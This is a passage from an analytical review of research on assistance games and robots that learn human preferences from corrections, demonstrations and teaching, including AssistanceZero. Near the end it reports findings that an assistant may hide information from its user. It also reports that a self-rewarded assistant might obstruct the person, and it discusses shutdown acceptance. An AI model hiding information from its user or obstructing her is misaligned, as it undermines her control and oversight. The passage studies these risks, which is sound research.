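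Their solution is to estimate $\beta$, the reliability of the person, from each push. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it more or less straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways, she has used much more force than the change in height required, so she probably wanted something else. Let $u$ be her push and $u^*$ the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate is

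$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\big(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\big)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, or seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose $\lVert u \rVert^2$ is 10. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, $\hat\beta$ is 3.5, but if it has a squared size of 3, $\hat\beta$ is only 0.5. The robot uses $\hat\beta$ to judge how likely it is that the push concerned a feature it knows about, and scales its learning to match. Written with rewards instead of costs, the rule becomes

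$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\, w\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. At $w = 1$ this is the rule from 2017, and at $w = 0$ the robot learns nothing from the push.

Bobu's group tested this with 12 people, on two tasks where the robot had the feature they were correcting and two where it didn't. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push ($p = 0.001$). When the robot had the feature, caution made no significant difference ($p = 0.9991$). Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot ($p = 0.0046$), but they didn't rate it significantly differently on whether it did the task the way they wanted ($p = 0.348$). These ratings make sense, since ignoring a push stops the robot from getting worse but doesn't give it the missing feature.

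*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to full demonstrations and reports a case where it goes wrong. The researchers asked people to show the arm how to keep a cup close to the table. Under the robot's formula, the best demonstration immediately lowers the cup to just above the table and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which looks more natural but scored poorly, and the robot identified the objective clearly only after combining 12 demonstrations. Bobu and her co-authors acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people move.

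The safety work supplied part of the motivation here, but not the model. The 2018 paper doesn't cite the assistance game, but it does cite *Inverse Reward Design* and *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, two 2017 papers by the game's authors and Smitha Milli. *Inverse Reward Design* treats the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about the one the designer intended. In 2020 Bobu's group explained that they left out game theory because they assume that someone correcting a robot mostly reacts to what the robot is already doing. They would need game theory to model a person who considers how the robot will respond.

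### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same inference to nearly everything a person might do around a robot. They treat an action as a choice $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of things the person could have done. A "grounding" function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, so that the robot can compare their rewards:

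$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Most of the work is in deciding what the alternatives were:

| What the person does | What the person could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| prefers one of two paths | prefer the other | the two paths |
| demonstrates a task | demonstrate it in any other way | all possible paths |
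| pushes the arm | push it differently | the planned path, bent by each possible push |
| switches the robot off | leave it running | stopping here and finishing the planned path |
| writes a reward function | write a different one | the behaviour each would produce in training |
| leaves a carpet untrodden | walk across it | past human movements that fit each state of the room |

The robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, as it did with the two pushes to the left in the running example. It can also choose what feedback to ask for next. In simulations on small grid maps, demonstrations were most informative early on, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning.

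Jeon and co-authors cite the off-switch game and inverse reward design, which account for two rows of the table, but not the assistance game itself. They model the human as a Boltzmann chooser whose policy they specify in advance. Their stated aim is still very close to the 2016 recommendation, since they argue that agents can't rely on a reward function "specified once and set in stone".

They also warn that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, it may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. In safety-critical systems such as autonomous cars, designers may need to fix some constraints beforehand. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that combining feedback as Jeon's group does requires prior information about the tasks people have in mind, so the method still needs the designer's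 list.

### Preferences learned before 2016

This change is hard to date to the assistance game because roboticists were already learning more than goals. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir put a probability distribution over whole reward functions and showed how to act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot should maximise the average reward in its belief once it has stopped learning, and they describe this result as a straightforward extension of that work. In 2012 Fern and Tadepalli, with Aaron Wilson, published a Bayesian method for learning a policy from people's preferences between trajectories.

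The rule for updating from pushes also predates the assistance game. Bajcsy and colleagues explain that it reduces to an online version of Maximum Margin Planning, a method from 2006, if the path bent by the push counts as a new demonstration. If the bent path is the robot's own path with one point moved, the rule is coactive learning, which Jain and colleagues applied to robot arms in 2013 and described more fully in a 2015 journal article. In their work, a user improves a path that the robot proposes, and the robot uses the improvement to do better next time. Bajcsy's group added learning during the current task from the force of a hand, and derived the rule from a POMDP.

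Researchers could also handle differences between users without the assistance game. By 2015, Nikolaidis and colleagues had learned types of user for human-robot teams, and a type that stands for a set of preferences is a $\theta$ with only a few possible values. Researchers also applied game theory to physical interaction separately from assistance games. According to Losey and colleagues, a 2016 paper by Li and co-authors modelled a person pushing a robot as a game, in which the robot learned how to weigh tracking errors against its own effort and the person's.

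This is strong evidence against a broad version of the claim about aims. Anyone who corrected Jain's robot in 2013 was correcting a wrong objective, and the robot was designed to learn from the correction. The work on pushes would probably have appeared around 2017 even without the assistance game, because it took its methods from Javdani, Jain and the IRL literature and shared their practical purpose. This research continues. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), which looks for corrections in changes to the robot's surroundings, cites the studies by Bajcsy, Losey and Bobu.

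A narrower claim still holds. Before 2016, these roboticists asked what the user preferred but assumed that the robot would accept the answer. "The Off-Switch Game" analyzes when a robot has a reason to accept it, and "Inverse Reward Design" examines whether a designer's reward function should be taken literally. The researchers who introduced the assistance game produced both papers within about a year, and Jeon's general formula later covered both. Bobu's question of whether any objective on the list is right belongs with them, though it is less directly linked to the assistance game.

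Even these concerns predate 2016. Norbert Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960, and in 2015 Soares and colleagues studied how to make an agent accept being switched off, but could at best make it indifferent. The new proposal was that a robot's uncertainty about its objective could give it a positive reason to accept correction. This changed the questions asked by a fairly small group of researchers, several of whom worked on both the safety papers and the robot arms. The arms they built in 2017 and 2018 still relied on a list of features and a fixed model of the user.

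## Whether people teach robots, and whether robots gain by expecting it

The robot arms that learned from pushes modeled people as reacting to the robot, never as trying to teach it. If the assistance game added the idea that people act partly to inform the robot, the game's practical value depends on whether people do this and whether a robot that expects it serves them better than one that doesn't.

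### Showing and doing

People act differently when someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) ran two online experiments with 60 people each. In the first, participants moved to one of three marked squares on a grid. One group earned a bonus for getting there. The other group's bonus depended on whether a partner could find the right square after seeing their route. Two routes to a square could be equally short, but one also led towards another square. On the trials that tested this, the second group took the less ambiguous route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the first group ($F(1,57) = 16.17$, $p < 0.001$), even though the end of either route would have identified the square.

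The second experiment used a floor with three colours of tile, where each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. People who were demonstrating the task crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and walked in loops where two safe colours met. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from the demonstrators' routes, even though it treated these routes as attempts to just do the task.

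The incentives closely match those of an assistance game, since the participants' bonus combined their own points with the learner's. However, the experimenters had told the participants that another person would learn from what they did.

*Show or Tell?* (2020) found much less teaching. Most of the people who taught a game by demonstration played for the highest possible score, and their totals did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone ($p = 0.35$). When teachers fell short of the best score, the researchers found no clear strategy behind it, such as collecting a single object to communicate its value. The result suggests that people don't readily give up points to teach, though comparing scores would miss teaching that doesn't lower them, such as choosing the more informative of two equally short routes.

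Neither experiment involved a robot. Some of Javdani's users did adapt to one, either by letting the arm do the reaching or by pushing against it, but adapting to a robot isn't the same as trying to give it information.

### Solving for a teacher and a pupil

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational human in the original solution of the game with a more realistic one. The robot moves first, and the person responds with probability

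$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big)$$

This is the Boltzmann formula again, except that the value $Q$ now depends on the robot's belief $b$. An action that corrects the belief is worth more because it leads to better help later. The robot uses the same formula to interpret what the person did:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

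The two equations are circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the interpretation depends on how valuable the action would be under each $\theta$. Fisac's group look for a fixed point, where the person's choices and the robot's interpretation agree, and compute it backwards from the last step of the task. There may be several fixed points, as with the two joystick buttons that could stand for either object. The group expect people to settle on the most obvious one, but this doesn't follow from the equations.

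They tried this in a simulated kitchen with four recipes. The table gives the share of meals that came out right:

| Simulated person | No teaching, literal robot | Teaching, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| very erratic ($\beta = 1$) | 24% | 29% |
| fairly erratic ($\beta = 2.5$) | 38% | 70% |
| fairly reliable ($\beta = 5$) | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Every simulated person behaved exactly as the robot assumed. The person also teaches only in the column where the robot expects teaching, so the comparison changes both the person's behavior and the robot's expectation at once.

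Malik and colleagues made larger games solvable, which let them separate the two. Their modified Bellman update uses the fact that a planner works backwards. By the time it evaluates a step, it already has the robot's planned response to everything the person might do. Since the person knows $\theta$, the planner can compute her best action directly and doesn't have to try every rule that assigns an action to each $\theta$. Suppose the robot's plan $\sigma$ is to do $a^R$ now and then follow plan $v(a^H)$, depending on what she does. Its value in state $s$, which includes $\theta$, is

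$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

The modification is the maximum over $a^H$, whereas an ordinary POMDP would fix the probability of the person's action in advance. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann-weighted average allows for a person who makes mistakes.

Malik's group prove that the version with the maximum still finds an optimal solution and reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs took 0.16 seconds.

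The solutions include behaviour that a designer would be unlikely to write by hand. In the game with the sandwich and the soup, the robot starts with meat. If the person wants soup, she then prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, because preparing an ingredient, even the bread she needs, would be more likely to confuse the robot. The pragmatic robot infers from her waiting that she doesn't want soup.

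The most informative result is in an appendix, where Malik's group paired simulated people with robots that had the wrong model of them. There were four recipes, and both of these robots assumed a perfectly rational person:

| Simulated person | Robot that expects teaching | Robot that does not |
|---|---|---|
| teaches, rational | 100% | 100% |
| teaches, with errors | 96% | 97% |
| does not teach, rational | 74% | 70% |
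| does not teach, with errors | 36% | 38% |

Whether the person taught made a large difference, but a robot gained almost nothing from expecting to be taught unless its model of the person also allowed for human error. Among robots that allowed for error and worked with people who taught, the one that expected teaching succeeded at least 97 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for the one that didn't.

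### Twelve cooks and two virtual robots

Malik's group also ran a pilot study with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected teaching and one that used IRL. They had two steps to finish a recipe, and the number of possible recipes varied from two to five. The robot that expected teaching did better across all tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$). Its advantage was significant with five recipes but not with fewer.

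Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot, and they rated it higher on every scale, including trust and fluency. But the experimenters had introduced it as a "student" that expected to be taught, and the other robot as an "observer" that would only watch. The labels may have influenced the ratings, and participants could tell from them when to teach. Many nevertheless said that they behaved similarly with both robots. One described "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible", which is teaching in the game's sense.

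The study by Malik's group is evidence that people can teach a robot in a short task, although the group calls it very preliminary. Each person did one trial per robot at each level of difficulty, so the clear result with five recipes comes from 12 trials per robot.

### The cost of expecting a lesson that isn't there

Milli and Dragan's *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* examines whether it is safer to interpret a teacher literally or to interpret someone who isn't teaching as if she were. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it may cross the grass and sees a person take an equally short path along the pavement. Someone who isn't teaching would do this half the time even if the grass were fine, but a teacher would always walk on the grass to show that it was allowed. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, lowers the probability that the grass is fine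 to one third. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is teaching, lowers it to zero. If the grass is fine and the person just happened to choose the pavement, the pragmatic robot has ruled out the truth on weak evidence. The literal robot's mistake with a teacher is milder because it only learns too little.

Their theorem is more general. Call the literal person $H_0$ and the teacher $H_1$. The literal robot $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, and the pragmatic robot $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. Write $U_{ij}$ for the payoff that person $H_i$ and robot $R_j$ share. Then

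$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}$$

The first inequality holds because $R_1$ is the best robot for a teacher, and the last because $R_0$ is the best robot for someone who isn't teaching. The middle one holds because $H_1$, by assumption, does at least as well with a literal robot as $H_0$ does. The literal robot's results therefore lie between the pragmatic robot's best and worst results.

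A designer chooses the robot but not the person, so to decide which robot to build, she needs to compare how much the pragmatic robot gains with people who teach it to how much it loses with everyone else. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it ranks the four payoffs without giving the differences between them.

The test on human data is harder to answer. Milli and Dragan gave the literal and pragmatic robots the demonstrations from Ho's experiment with coloured tiles and counted how often each identified the right reward function out of eight. As expected, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who were only doing the task. It had done better than the literal robot with simulated teachers, but with people who were trying to teach it did slightly worse, though that difference was not significant.

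One reason is that real teachers differ. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so the mixture explains only part of the result. People must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

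A more accurate model of the teachers didn't help either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what someone wants. Their example can be adapted to the table with the cup and the canteen. Of three people who want the cup, two push left and one pushes forward. Of six who want the canteen, two push forward and four push right. In an exact model, a third of each group pushes forward, so a robot starting from even odds learns nothing from a forward push. Another model wrongly has two thirds of the canteen group pushing forward. It predicts the pushes less well, but a robot using it would give the canteen a probability of two thirds after a forward push, which matches the share of people pushing forward who wanted it. The model's error here cancels the error in the robot's starting odds.

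### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a literal robot has a fault of its own, the inference ceiling that kept the person in their block task from getting the low shape. More generally, suppose that $k$ actions are equally good for the true goal and $m$ for a rival goal, and that every action that suits the true goal also suits the rival. Even if the robot assumes a perfectly rational person, its belief in the true goal after one such action can't exceed

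$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the probability it started with. For the low shape, $k = 1$ (the side) and $m = 2$ (the side or the top), so the ceiling is $2b/(1+b)$. That gives the earlier 0.33 for a prior of 0.2, and it stays below one half for any prior below one third.

They get past the ceiling by using four levels of reasoning. At level 0, a person (H0) works as if alone. At level 1, a robot (R1) interprets actions as H0's and responds, with occasional errors. At level 2, a person (H2) predicts R1's response to each possible action and chooses accordingly. At level 3, a robot (R3) interprets actions as H2's. They build only R3, and the other three are models inside its planner.

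Suppose each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each wrong one costs 1. With a prior of 0.2 for the low shape and a moderately error-prone R1 ($\beta = 1$), H2 expects these totals:

| H2 wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| the low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A block on top is better for the tall shape because it makes R1 certain of the shape, so R1 makes fewer mistakes. Each shape now has a different best action, so R3 can infer the low shape from a block at the side, whatever its prior.

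The signal depends on R1's errors. If R1 always chose its best response, both actions would be worth 0 for the low shape and 2 for the tall one, and H2 would have no reason to prefer either. The signal also depends on the person noticing small differences in value. If R3 assumes that she chooses with $\beta = 1$, a block at the side raises its belief in the low shape only from 0.2 to 0.31, which is no better than the literal ceiling. With $\beta = 5$, the belief rises to 0.71.

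Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this scheme solves the whole game in one step under two conditions. First, the best actions for each goal must not overlap with those for any other goal. Second, signalling must lose no value, meaning that a team in which both knew the goal could have started with the same action. Their algorithm checks these conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The paperclip game fails the second condition because its human gave up a little value to send a clearer signal. The first condition fails whenever there are more goals than actions, so a user who can only push left or right cannot single out one of three objects in one step.

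They tested all this without human participants, by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block task for different priors and levels of rationality. They answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what the person does, and so gives her more control, even if its model of her is wrong.

That is true, but the robot also responds more strongly to actions that were not meant as signals. Suppose that people want the low shape 20 percent of the time, that the robot's prior is correct, and that everyone acts without errors. The share of structures that come out right is then:

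| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| People who teach | 80% | 100% |
| People who do not | 80% | 60% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it fails everyone who wants the low one. The pragmatic robot fails people who want the tall shape but start at the side without meaning anything by it. In this task, the pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of its users teach. With a prior of 0.1, more than three quarters would have to teach. The case for the pragmatic robot is stronger if the standard is that a person who understands it can always get what she wants, which is what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mean by calling it corrigible.

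### When the robot does the informing

Roboticists had already worked out a version of this with the roles reversed. In 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, considered a robot that reaches for one of two objects while a person watches and tries to guess which. The robot knows the goal and the person has to infer it. They modelled the observer with the same formula that their shared-autonomy system used to predict users, and scored a path $\xi$ by how soon it gives the true goal $g^*$ away:

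$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P\big(g^* \mid \text{path up to } t\big)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger for earlier moments. The program starts with the most direct path and keeps adjusting it to raise the score, so the arm swings out to the right to make clear that it isn't reaching for the object on the left. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, had shown that the path that makes the robot's goal clearest can differ from the one people expect.

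Under the formula, a wider swing always scores higher, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited the path's cost and tested seven limits. They recruited 320 participants to watch a video of a moving point and stop it when they felt sure of the goal. Moderate exaggeration helped significantly, and the average score was highest at a limit of 40. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of the path were more confident at a limit of 40 than at limits of 0 or 320. With the widest swing, more of them believed the robot was going for neither object.

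The legible robot does what the pedagogic human does in the assistance game, and the observer interprets it as a literal robot would interpret the human. The important practical difference is that Dragan and Srinivasa could program the teacher and measure how far it could exaggerate before people stopped understanding it, whereas the designer of a pragmatic robot controls only the pupil and has to guess how each user will teach.

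People do teach when they know that someone is learning, at least in short tasks, but the case for building a robot that expects it is weak. Ho's IRL algorithm benefited from teaching even though it assumed there was none, and so did one of the literal robots in Malik's simulations. The comparison with people that favours the pragmatic robot is a pilot study whose 12 participants knew which robot was the student. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier for people to teach, and on present evidence that is the more promising approach.

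## What remains of the game when the human model is fixed

A literal robot needs a model of how people act, but it doesn't need them to act with the robot in mind. A designer can therefore build the model from a formula or recordings, then plan the robot's behaviour against it. The robot is then the only player left in the assistance game. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire et al., 2020) shows that the robot's best response to such a fixed human solves a single-agent POMDP. This POMDP is a hidden-goal MDP under another name, which is the best technical argument that assistance games relabel existing work.

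### Taking the human out of the tuple

Start from the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Now fix the human's policy as $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, so that a user who wants the cup pushes left with probability 0.8, whatever the robot's policy is. Her next move is then a random event with known odds, like a door that sometimes sticks. Averaging over it gives the robot its own transition probabilities and rewards:

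$$T_\pi(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

$$R_\pi(s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Only the robot's actions are left to choose. The full state is $(s, \theta)$, of which the robot sees $s$. It also sees each human action, and that changes its belief:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

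The probability of the next state belongs in this product too, but it is the same for every $\theta$ and cancels. What remains is the update that raised the cup from 0.5 to 0.73 after one push. The other parts translate directly:

| Assistance game with a fixed human | Hidden-goal MDP |
|---|---|
| states $S$ | states $S$ |
| reward parameters $\Theta$ | goals $G$ |
| human actions $A^H$, robot actions $A^R$ | the person's actions $A$, the assistant's actions $A'$ |
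| transitions $T$, shared reward $R$ | transitions $T$, reward $R$ from the person's point of view |
| the fixed policy $\pi^H$ | the given policy $\pi$ |
| joint starting distribution $P_0$ | separate distributions $I_S$ and $I_G$ |
| discount factor $\gamma$ | a limit on the number of steps |

A few details differ. The two players in the game move at the same time, while Fern and colleagues have them take turns. One can reproduce simultaneous moves by recording the assistant's move in the state, letting the person act without regard to it, and then applying both moves. Their helper-action MDPs already keep such a record. The game also allows the starting state to depend on $\theta$. A hidden-goal MDP can reproduce this with an extra first step, because its transitions may depend on the goal. The only real extension is a continuous $\Theta$ in place of the finite list of goals, and for most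 purposes a fine grid of values would replace it.

When the human model is fixed, the game is a relabeling in the strict sense. It also takes much less computation to solve, because the planner chooses among the robot's actions rather than the coordinator's far more numerous instructions.

The reduction requires the human's policy to be fixed, but the policy can be complex. It could even be the pedagogic policy from a solution of the full game. If the policy depends on earlier events, the state has to include a record of them.

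### Learning and acting with one policy

Shah's group compared assistance with reward learning, in which a robot first learns a reward function from human feedback and then acts on it. In the POMDP, a single policy both learns and acts. The group argues that this lets the robot ask a question when the answer is useful, wait for evidence, or hedge between goals.

Suppose a user wants one of two objects, a cup or something else, and a robot has to fetch it (the numbers here are invented). Reaching for the right object takes 4 seconds, and guessing wrong and then correcting the mistake takes 9. The robot can also ask a question, which takes 1 second and which the user always answers correctly. At even odds, guessing takes 6.5 seconds on average and asking first takes 5, so the robot should ask. Once the probability that the user wants the cup is above 0.8, guessing is faster. If the objects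 stood side by side, so that a wrong guess took only 5 seconds, guessing would always be faster. A system that asks whenever it is unsure, and acts only afterwards, would still ask in these last two cases.

Hidden-goal planners could already do this in principle. An assistant's policy can depend on the whole history of the round, so the optimal policy accounts for what each action will reveal. A question can be one of the assistant's actions, and the answer can be a user action whose probability depends on the goal. Working systems already did some of this. The kitchen assistant waited, Javdani's arm hedged, and the game sidekick POMCoP planned questions.

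Shah makes a good argument against learning a reward first and only then acting on it. But the argument doesn't distinguish assistance games from hidden-goal planning, because a hidden-goal planner that solves its POMDP properly already behaves the way Shah describes.

Later work on the single-agent version has improved the model of the person instead of restoring the second player. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, point out that Fern's, Hadfield-Menell's and Shah's groups all assume that the designer knows everything about the person except the reward. Because someone might reject good advice out of bias, De Peuter and Kaski's assistant keeps a belief about biases as well as rewards, and plans with a tree search that accounts for what each piece of advice will reveal. In their user model, the person thinks of an action and then switches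 to the recommended one with a probability that depends on how much better it looks. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, an assistant that inferred biases did better than one that didn't.

This is more than Fern's group did, but it still fits their definition, because a "goal" can be a pair of an object and a bias. The person's policy then depends on both, while the reward depends only on the object.

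### Building houses in Minecraft

The strongest system built as an assistance game also fixes the human model. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places. Only the person can see the plan of the house, $\theta$, which assigns one of ten block types (including air) to each place. $\theta$ has over $10^{400}$ possible values, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Each correct placement or removal of a block, by either player, earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

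Fern's planner worked out a value for every goal and averaged them, which is impossible with this many houses. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go with a neural network and a tree search. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating moves, so it has to know the next state and the reward. In the house-building game, the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on $\theta$. Laidlaw's group therefore trained the network to predict both from the history $h$ of the game, as well as to suggest moves and estimate their long-run value. The search samples a likely human action and scores the pair of actions by its average reward:

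$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here $h'$ is the history with the new actions added. The belief $\hat{p}$ is learned from many simulated games instead of computed with Bayes' rule. The network predicts the block at each place separately, so it never lists the houses. If it gives a probability of 0.7 (an invented figure) that a plank belongs in an empty place, putting one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the probability is below one half, it is better to leave the place empty.

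Laidlaw's group compared this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error without a separate model of the goal. Most of the blocks the PPO assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The baseline version contributed about 0 percent of the house, and the best variant, which was rewarded only for the assistant's own actions, contributed 7.2 percent. The researchers warn that an assistant rewarded this way no longer solves the game and could be dangerous, since it might gain by stopping the person from building. A shared reward removes that incentive, but Fern's assistant also had one.

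The assistants played 1,000 games, on houses that were not in the training data, with a simulated person trained to imitate people. On its own, the simulated person placed or broke 200 blocks and finished 71 percent of the house. With AssistanceZero, it placed or broke 158 blocks, and the two together finished 80 percent. The assistant built 27 percent of the house. Switching off the tree search after training made no difference, so the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

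The researchers put much of their work into the human model and compared eight versions. The models that simply pursued reward, including one that approximates the Boltzmann formula, imitated people poorly. They finished at least 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. Assistants trained with these models did worst when paired with other simulated people. Pure imitation, learned from 18 recorded sessions with five people, predicted single actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise, called piKL, uses the imitation model to guide a tree search and finished 26 percent in three minutes. These results give reason to doubt the Boltzmann formula, which most earlier systems use, at least for long tasks with thousands of possible actions.

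For the human study, Laidlaw's group used an assistant trained with piKL, so the fall from 200 to 158 actions belongs to a different assistant. Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert, in an order that varied. They rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5:

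| Helper | Mean rating (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided $p < 0.05$). They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others of the same kind.

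For a study of this size, that is good evidence that the assistant helps. It is weaker evidence about the rival method, which had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to imitate, and it doesn't test the two-player part of the game. Laidlaw's group, who credit the framework to both Fern's paper and the 2016 one, describe their method as fixing a policy for the human and solving the resulting POMDP, which is a hidden-goal MDP with a very large number of possible goals. Their solver is new, and it draws more on AlphaZero than on the original game. Half of the recorded sessions included a human helper, so the imitation model of the human may have learned some of the ways people teach, but it follows the same policy whatever assistant it works with.

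### The missing belief

Laidlaw and colleagues also make the two models look closer than they are. They cite the 2016 results as showing that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a weaker corollary, in which the human's policy may also depend on the robot's belief $b$.

A small example shows that the belief can't be left out in general. Suppose there are four equally likely objects, and the user has two buttons that move nothing. The robot reaches for an object after two presses. She can identify any object with a two-press code. The first press narrows the options to two objects, and the second picks one. Her second press depends on what the robot has learned from the first. If her policy depends only on $\theta$ and the state, and the state doesn't record the first press, she has to choose between the buttons with the same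 probabilities both times. The robot then gets the right object at most 62.5 percent of the time, even if it has an exact model of her policy.

The error doesn't affect the experiments. The paper presents the restriction as a simplification, and its imitation model does use the history, because that predicted people better. But Fern's definition allows exactly this kind of policy, one that depends only on the state and the goal. If the person's policy can't depend on the robot's belief, the person can no longer teach while the robot is unsure and stop once it has understood.

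### When a helpful robot hides something

The game is still needed for results about people who reason about the robot's policy. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) let the user and the assistant each see only part of the state, and ask whether an assistant that shares the user's reward would ever hide information from her. They call an action observation-interfering if another action has the same effect on the state and the reward but gives her a strictly more informative observation.

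They prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the user can observe, even when the user is optimal. Suppose the robot arm has a display showing how full the cup is, and only the robot can detect cracks. Turning the display off has no effect except to hide the level from the user. But if she understands that the robot turns it off only for cracked cups, a dark display tells her that the cup is cracked, which is more useful to her than knowing the level. She would never find out about the crack if the robot always left the display on.

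This seems to conflict with a classic theorem that a single decision-maker never loses by having more information. Emmons and his co-authors resolve the conflict by judging whole policies. In the invented case, the robot's policy reveals every crack and shows the level of every sound cup, so it gives the user at least as much information as a display that is always on. They prove that an optimal solution without interference in this sense always exists. The user does need to know the assistant's policy, because otherwise she would think a dark display was broken.

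That result needs two strategic players, because the dark display has a meaning only if the user interprets it as part of a policy. Two other incentives that Emmons's group identify arise with a fixed human. One comes from users who take whatever looks best immediately. If such a user can see that the cup is empty, she will take the canteen even if she prefers the cup. If the robot hides this, it can learn from her choice which one she prefers, and that information may be worth the wasted reach if she chooses the empty cup. The incentive disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the robot her preferences directly.

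The other comes from Boltzmann-rational users, who can make more mistakes when they know more. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the cup is always the better choice, by 2 points half the time and by 8 the other half. With $\beta = 1$, a user who can see which case applies picks the cup 88 percent of the time when the advantage is 2 points and almost always when it is 8, and gains 4.88 points on average. A user who can't acts on the average advantage of 5 points, picks the cup 99 percent of the time, and gains 4.97. An ordinary planner with this user model would therefore hide the information, which is a reason to be careful with the formula.

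Private information on both sides also rules out the 2016 paper's shortcut, so finding an optimal pair of policies is as hard as in a general Dec-POMDP.

### Two learners and a limit of 63 percent

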